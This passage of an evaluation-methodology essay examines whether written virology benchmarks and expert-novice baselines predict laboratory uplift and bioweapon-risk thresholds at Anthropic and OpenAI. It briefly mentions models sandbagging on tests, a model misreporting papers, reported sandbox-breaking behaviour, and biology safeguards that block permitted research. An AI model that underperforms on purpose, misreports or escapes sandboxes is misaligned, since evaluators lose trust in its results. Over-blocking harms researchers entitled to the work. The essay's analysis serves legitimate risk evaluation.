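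The same could apply to written questions, since one of Zhang and colleagues' participants compared answering a virology question to solving a logic puzzle. An evaluator could check by giving experts and novices a short reasoning test and comparing experts with novices who had similar scores on it. The problem may be smaller when the novices are university students. Active Site's participants averaged about 115 on a test where the general average is 100, so they may have reasoned about as well as many scientists.

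#### Why biology experience seemed not to matter

Biology experience had almost no relation to success across all participants (odds ratio 1.02), but Active Site had deliberately excluded anyone with much experience. Participants averaged less than 5 on a survey of experience scored from 0 to 30, with a standard deviation of about 4.6. The study therefore compared only people with almost no experience and people with slightly more.

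A scientist who scored 30 would be more than five standard deviations above the average participant. The interval around the odds ratio of 1.02 runs from 0.72 to 1.43 per standard deviation. Over five standard deviations, that becomes a range from about a fifth of the odds (0.72^5) to about six times the odds (1.43^5), and there is no reason to think that the relation stays the same that far above the average. The trial therefore can't show what years of training add, because it only compared people who had little training.

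### The ten-person pilot

The smaller trial at Los Alamos has similar limits. Romero-Severson and colleagues had a technician complete the procedure beforehand to check that the materials worked, but did not test a group of trained scientists. Three of the four people who finished on the first attempt were in the AI group, but if AI made no difference, at least three of the four would still be in that group about 26% of the time.

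After a second attempt, the difference narrowed to four of five people with AI and three of five without. A laboratory analysis then confirmed the intended product for only three people with AI and two without, so one person in each group had completed every step without a confirmed result. Researchers linking written scores to laboratory success would need to decide in advance whether success means finishing the steps or getting the right product, because a written test might predict the first better than the second.

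During preparation for the pilot, volunteers also tried a version of ChatGPT with vision and voice features. It repeatedly gave instructions to press a red button on equipment that had none. Written questions rarely reveal this kind of error because they don't depend on the particular machine in front of the user.

### What a link between written and bench scores would show

Nobody appears to have published a study in which the same people took one of these written biology tests and then attempted a laboratory task. Active Site could easily have added a written biology test to its study, since its participants were already on site for eight weeks and most of them took a reasoning test.

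The result would be a correlation showing how well a person's written score predicts their bench work. Suppose half of a group succeeds at a laboratory task, and written and practical ability both follow a bell curve. The table shows how often people who score in the top and bottom halves on the written test would succeed.

| Correlation | Top half on the written test | Bottom half |
|---|---|---|
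| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.3 | 60% | 40% |
| 0.6 | 70% | 30% |
| 0.9 | 86% | 14% |

If the correlation between written scores and laboratory success were 0.3, the written test would be somewhat useful for comparing groups but poor at identifying individuals who could do the work. If it were 0.9, the test would be a good substitute for the laboratory task.

A low correlation could also come from poor measurement. If the true correlation were 0.6, and the written test and the laboratory result each had a reliability of 0.50, the observed correlation would be about 0.3 (0.6 × √(0.5 × 0.5)). Judging each person on several attempts would make the laboratory result more reliable. Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend dividing a procedure into parts that people can attempt even after failing an earlier one, which would provide several results for each person. Active Site let people start the virus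 task only after they had succeeded at cell culture, so many participants have no real result for the virus task.

The choice of participants matters too. Novices average about 5% on the Virology Capabilities Test, so a novice who answered 20 questions would typically get one right, give or take one by luck alone. Novices' scores would therefore hardly correlate with anything. The study would need easier questions or participants with a wider range of training, though not a mixture of beginners and professors.

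A strong correlation between written scores and laboratory success among people with similar training would be good evidence that the test reflects practical skill in people. It would not show that higher-scoring models are more useful in a lab. To test that, evaluators need to compare the scores of several models with the laboratory success of the beginners who use them.

METR published a proposal by Righetti that would gradually supply such data. Evaluators would run a laboratory trial about every six months and use the results to check the written tests that developers run on each new model in between. But if each trial gave one overall result, two years would yield only four data points, and a correlation across four points has to exceed 0.95 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Success could also rise over those two years because users gain experience with AI. Testing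 four or five models of different strength in a single trial would avoid this second problem, though the group using each model would need enough people.

Romero-Severson and colleagues suggest starting from the laboratory instead, by running large trials, finding the points where AI helps or misleads beginners, and turning those points into questions for future models. The wrong DNA plans in Active Site's trial would be an obvious source of such questions. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced a test with a related aim. Its 100 tasks use raw experimental data, including ambiguous images and conflicting observations, and seem closer to daily laboratory work than multiple-choice questions are. So far, however, the test has measured AI agents rather than people doing laboratory work.

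## Does a task that needs an expert measure a dangerous skill?

An expert–novice gap shows that trained people do better at a task, but not whether anyone could use the skill to cause harm. Suppose experienced cheesemakers scored 22% on a test about why a batch of blue cheese had failed, and untrained people scored 5%. That 17-point gap would be about the same as on the Virology Capabilities Test. An AI model that scored 58% would beat most cheesemakers, but nobody would restrict access to it for that reason.

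SecureBio says that the virology test does not measure hazard as such, because every technique in it is a standard method that researchers use daily for beneficial work, and because the test leaves out the material SecureBio judged most hazardous. It claims that models can give troubleshooting advice that usually takes years of training, and that this applies equally to harmless methods and to the most worrying ones. An evaluator needs further premises to draw a conclusion about danger from that claim.

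### What else has to be true

The skill must be a bottleneck, meaning that people who want to cause harm usually fail because they lack it. Suppose a project needs planning, laboratory work and some later steps, and an untrained group has a 50% chance of managing the planning, a 5% chance of managing the laboratory work and a 20% chance of managing the later steps. If these chances are independent, the group has a 0.5% chance of completing the whole project.

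| Stage that a model makes certain to succeed | Chance that the whole project succeeds |
|---|---|
| None | 0.5% |
| Planning | 1% |
| Laboratory work | 10% |

Perfect help with planning doubles the chance of success, while perfect help in the laboratory multiplies it by 20. But a planning test and a laboratory test could have the same expert–novice gap, in which case the gaps would not show which kind of help matters more.

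In its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI hypothesizes that learning wet-lab skills, especially tacit knowledge and troubleshooting, is one of the main obstacles to known biological and chemical threats. Romero-Severson and colleagues take a similar view, while Jia, Bostock and Mak doubt that inexperience is a reliable safeguard. If the barrier was always low, untrained people are more dangerous than most biosecurity professionals assume, but a model that supplies tacit knowledge adds less to the danger. Models add a lot to the danger if they are what is lowering the barrier. Active Site's trial suggests that the main obstacle varies by task, since many of its participants failed at DNA assembly because of a bad plan.

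A second requirement is that people can't easily get the skill elsewhere. SecureBio's web-search filter helps meet this requirement by removing questions that an outsider could answer online. But the filter did not cover other sources a determined person could use, such as a knowledgeable friend or another AI model. Models from several companies now do well on the virology questions, which reduces the difference that releasing or withholding any one of them makes. The availability of other models doesn't make the advice harmless, though, and every company could use it to excuse releasing its next model.

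The test must also sample the dangerous skill fairly. If models advise equally well on all virology methods, leaving the most hazardous ones out of the test has little effect on the result. But a developer might remove hazardous papers from a model's training data, and the model could then score, for example, 55% on standard methods and 20% on the hazardous ones the test leaves out. A harmful project would also need much more than virology. Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5 describes an exercise in which five three-person teams used the model to develop harmful scenarios. The teams reported moderate to high uplift at most stages but less with acquisition and production, and every plan had critical gaps.

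An evaluator who thinks each of these three premises is 70% likely to be true, independently of the others, should be about 34% confident that all three are true (0.7³). A larger expert–novice gap would not raise that figure, because none of the premises is about the gap.

### Which people matter for each threshold

Anthropic judges its models against two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 and CB-2. The first two rows of the table summarise the definitions in Anthropic's September 2026 card for Mythos 5.1, and the third row follows from them.

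| | CB-1 | CB-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Who gets the help | People with a basic technical background, such as a science degree | A well-resourced team |
| What the model would do | Significantly help them make or obtain, and use, a known kind of weapon | Replace one of the few world-leading specialists needed to develop a new kind |
| Most relevant comparison | Such people with the model and without it | Teams using the model and teams with a leading specialist |

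The usual baselines don't come from the people in CB-1's definition. The English and film graduates in Zhang and colleagues' study had less technical training than those people, and the virologists had far more. Active Site's undergraduates were closer, but they have no reported virology scores. Science graduates from outside biology would fit the definition well, and their unaided score would show how much a model could raise it.

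Novice scores matter little for CB-2, because whether untrained people score 0% or 20% on a test has no bearing on whether a model can replace one of the world's best specialists. An average expert score isn't much more useful. A model could outscore nearly all of SecureBio's virologists and still be unable to do what a leading specialist does on a long project.

CB-2 is based on the assumption that scarce expertise is now the main barrier to developing new weapons. If the main barrier were money, materials or production, a model could replace the specialist and the team would still fail.

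### How Anthropic used human scores in 2026

Expert scores now play a minor part in Anthropic's decisions about CB-1. Mythos 5.1 scored far above the virologists' average, and its scores of 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology planning tasks passed Anthropic's benchmark of 0.80. Anthropic concluded only that the model "may" cross the threshold, and applied the safeguards as a precaution. In June, Anthropic said that it would assume Mythos 5 had CB-1 capability because of the model's general strength, unless it found compelling evidence otherwise. Anthropic also treated Opus 5, released in July, as having CB-1 capabilities but not CB-2.

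For CB-2, Anthropic used a stronger group of people. Since 2018, Dyno Therapeutics, a biotechnology company, has given a design task to 57 people from the top of the American job market for machine learning in biology. Each person gets a set of RNA sequences with measured scores, predicts the scores of other sequences, and designs new ones that should score highly. Nobody has published the data, so a model can't have memorised the answers. Anthropic set one benchmark at the 75th percentile of these people's scores and another at the highest score.

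On average, Mythos 5.1 passed the 90th percentile at prediction and the 75th at design. One of its eight attempts beat the best person at prediction. Anthropic concluded that the model matches the top people in that job market on this kind of task but has not reached CB-2. Anthropic considers success on the task necessary but not sufficient for designing new biological sequences.

The decisive weaknesses appeared during longer work with people. Mythos 5.1 seldom produced new ideas, accepted whatever framing a user gave it, sometimes misreported a paper's findings, and drew up plans that ignored limits on space or staff. A test with fixed questions and answers would reveal few of these faults. No expert had yet rated a model as equal to a world-leading specialist.

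Anthropic also gave general reasons for discounting high scores when it assessed Mythos 5. Performance in real settings tends to lag behind performance on well-defined tasks, and getting the best scientific work out of a model still takes a lot of expertise. Anthropic also could not test the model's biological designs in a laboratory, which leaves uncertainty in both directions because the designs might be better or worse than they look.

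#### A close decision in June

Anthropic called its June judgement on CB-2 "much less clear" than earlier ones, and thought that models might already be able to replace world-class experts in a few areas. Its strongest evidence was an earlier run of the crop-protection exercise. Three teams included a plant disease specialist, three included a general microbiologist, and all six used Mythos 5. Two of the generalist teams beat all three specialist teams on both scientific quality and feasibility.

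This comparison fits CB-2 much better than a virology score does, because it tests whether people without the rare expertise can match people who have it. But six teams are too few to draw a conclusion from. Even if specialist training made no difference, generalists would take the top two places one time in five. In the later run with Mythos 5.1, the specialists did slightly better. The model had improved a little by then, so the reversal probably reflects who was on the teams.

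The June card had no unaided teams for comparison, so graders had to estimate how long the plans would have taken without AI. They guessed between 40 and 95 working days, compared with the 16 hours the teams took with it. Even if that is right, it measures only speed, because a team that could have finished in 95 days without the model did not need it to replace a specialist.

### An outside review of the Mythos 5.1 decision

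Outside reviewers who read the published evidence agreed that Mythos 5.1 probably falls short of CB-2, but they criticised how much the decision depended on a few people's opinions. For example, only three chemistry experts rated the model. If the two who found it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist gave it a 3 on the scale from 0 to 4, the ratings were 3, 3 and 0. Their average is 2, with a 95% confidence interval of about 4.3 points either way, which extends past both ends of the scale.

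The reviewers also suspected that the RNA task understated what the model could do. People had two to three hours, while the model had two hours of tool use and a million tokens (the word fragments it reads and writes), which would cost about $50. The reviewers estimated that people had two to ten times as many resources. Cost is a crude way to compare a person with a model, but Anthropic's results give the concern some support. Mythos 5.1 improved on every measure when it had 24 hours, twice as many tokens and eight scored attempts by an earlier model to learn from. Those attempts may account for much of the improvement, so Anthropic would need to test the longer allowance without them.

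Their most serious complaint was that Anthropic had published no independent assessment of the model's chemical and biological risk. Frontier Design Group ran the crop exercise, but that was one of several pieces of evidence. An outside assessor with access to the unpublished material could check whether the experts' comments support the weaknesses that Anthropic considered decisive. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute, Frontier Design and METR all tested the next model, Mythos 5.2, before its release. The METR findings that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes are about AI research, not biology.

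Mowshowitz agreed that Mythos 5.2 had not reached the CB-2 threshold but wanted to know what score would have met it. Without an answer, a company can find each new model modestly better than the last and never conclude that one has crossed the threshold. Anthropic could commit in advance to treating a specific result as crossing it, such as generalist teams matching specialist teams in an exercise with at least eight teams of each kind. This rule would sometimes give the wrong answer, but outsiders could check whether the company had followed it.

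### OpenAI's version

OpenAI calls its two levels High and Critical. A model is High in biology and chemistry if it can meaningfully help a novice create a known severe threat. OpenAI checks for this partly with four written tests, and uses experts' scores to set the threshold for each. In the last column, refusals count as right answers, to give an upper limit on what GPT-6 Astra can do.

| Test | Expert threshold | GPT-6 Astra | With refusals counted as right |
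|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| ProtocolQA, open-ended | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

The 31% is an estimated 80th-percentile score among 36 virologists. The 80% is a consensus score, found by taking the experts' most common answer to each question. OpenAI now describes the 54% on ProtocolQA as an 80th-percentile score, although its deep research card called it a consensus score.

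Astra passed three of the four thresholds once OpenAI allowed for refusals. OpenAI treated it as High as a precaution, but said further laboratory studies might change that conclusion. The definition of High is about novices, but none of the thresholds is a novice score. The thresholds show whether the model answers as well as a good specialist. To judge whether it would help a novice, OpenAI has to rely on its laboratory studies and its hypothesis about bottlenecks.

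A model reaches Critical if it could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or could complete the whole process without a person. Under CB-2, by contrast, the model takes the place of a rare expert. OpenAI tests for Critical with four biological prediction tasks, such as predicting how changes to a well-studied human protein affect its function. Astra fell short of the threshold on all four. These tests do not compare experts with the model to experts without it, which is the natural comparison for Critical.

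OpenAI based those thresholds on its discussions and experts' advice, including a survey of 14 outside experts for three of the tests, rather than on a human baseline. It calls the thresholds preliminary. Human scores might not have been a better basis, since someone predicting hundreds of laboratory measurements depends heavily on software. But expert opinion can be far off, as the virologists' forecasts for Active Site's trial were.

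OpenAI's newest model, GPT-6.2 Astra, is also rated High, not Critical. Mowshowitz reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that the model's results fell slightly on the tests for High and rose slightly overall on the tests for Critical. Mowshowitz doubts that the model deserves the Critical label but is not confident.

### When a low score is not reassuring

A score below the experts' doesn't prove that a model is safe. A model that scored 15% on the virology test would do worse than the average virologist, but its score would be three times that of the unaided novices in Zhang and colleagues' study. Someone who starts at 5% could improve with help from a model less skilled than a virologist.

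The score may also understate a model's ability because the model refuses some questions. Judging by the figures, Astra got 38 of OpenAI's 60 tacit-knowledge questions right, got 6 wrong, and refused or avoided the other 16. Its plain score of 63.3% is well below the 80% threshold, but it was right on 86% of the questions it answered. A user who got around the refusals might get much better help than the plain score would lead one to expect.

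Anthropic's Mythos 5 was a milder case. It scored 0.77 on one of the long virology tasks, below both the 0.80 benchmark and Mythos Preview's 0.81. Its answers were shorter and skipped small steps that the marking scheme rewarded. Anthropic didn't regard the lower score as a real loss of ability.

In a test that OpenAI has since decided to retire, a model had to find the one protein out of five that binds to a target, without being told that there was only one. OpenAI had set the threshold at 30% on experts' advice, and Astra scored 0%. Picking one protein at random would be right about 20% of the time, so Astra's score probably reflects its approach to answering more than its knowledge of biology.

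Models may also detect that they are being tested and deliberately do worse, which researchers call sandbagging. Mowshowitz raises this worry about the slight fall in GPT-6.2 Astra's scores, without evidence that it happened there.

### When a high score is not proof of danger

A score above the experts' does not show that a model can help someone build a weapon. In Active Site's study, participants using models that had outscored experts on written tests completed the core laboratory sequence no more often than people with only the internet. Mythos 5.1 matched leading specialists on the RNA task but still made errors that took expertise to catch.

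Developers can still have good reason to add safeguards before they have proof that a model is dangerous. Suppose that leaving a dangerous model unprotected is 50 times as bad as protecting a harmless one. If the safeguards work, a company should apply them whenever the chance of real danger exceeds about 2% (1 ÷ 51). OpenAI reasoned similarly when it treated ChatGPT agent as High without definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm. An expert-level score can be enough to justify safeguards even when it is much too weak to show that the model is dangerous.

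Overly cautious safeguards mostly hinder people doing ordinary biology. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5, with programs that detect and block many biology requests. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company cut those blocks by about 85% in August 2026 because too many were false alarms. Dual-use work such as virology and toxicology stayed off limits. Help Net Security reports that blocks fell by about another 40% between Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2, but Fable 5.2 still blocks most biology research tasks and passes them to the weaker Opus 5.

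Restrictions can be narrower if they depend on the subject of a request. SecureBio suggests that public models should not give expert guidance on the methods most useful for causing mass harm, while legitimate researchers and institutions keep access under additional oversight. Specialists would have to use their knowledge of the methods to decide which ones to restrict. They couldn't rely on how hard a question is, because a virology question and a cheesemaking question can be equally hard.
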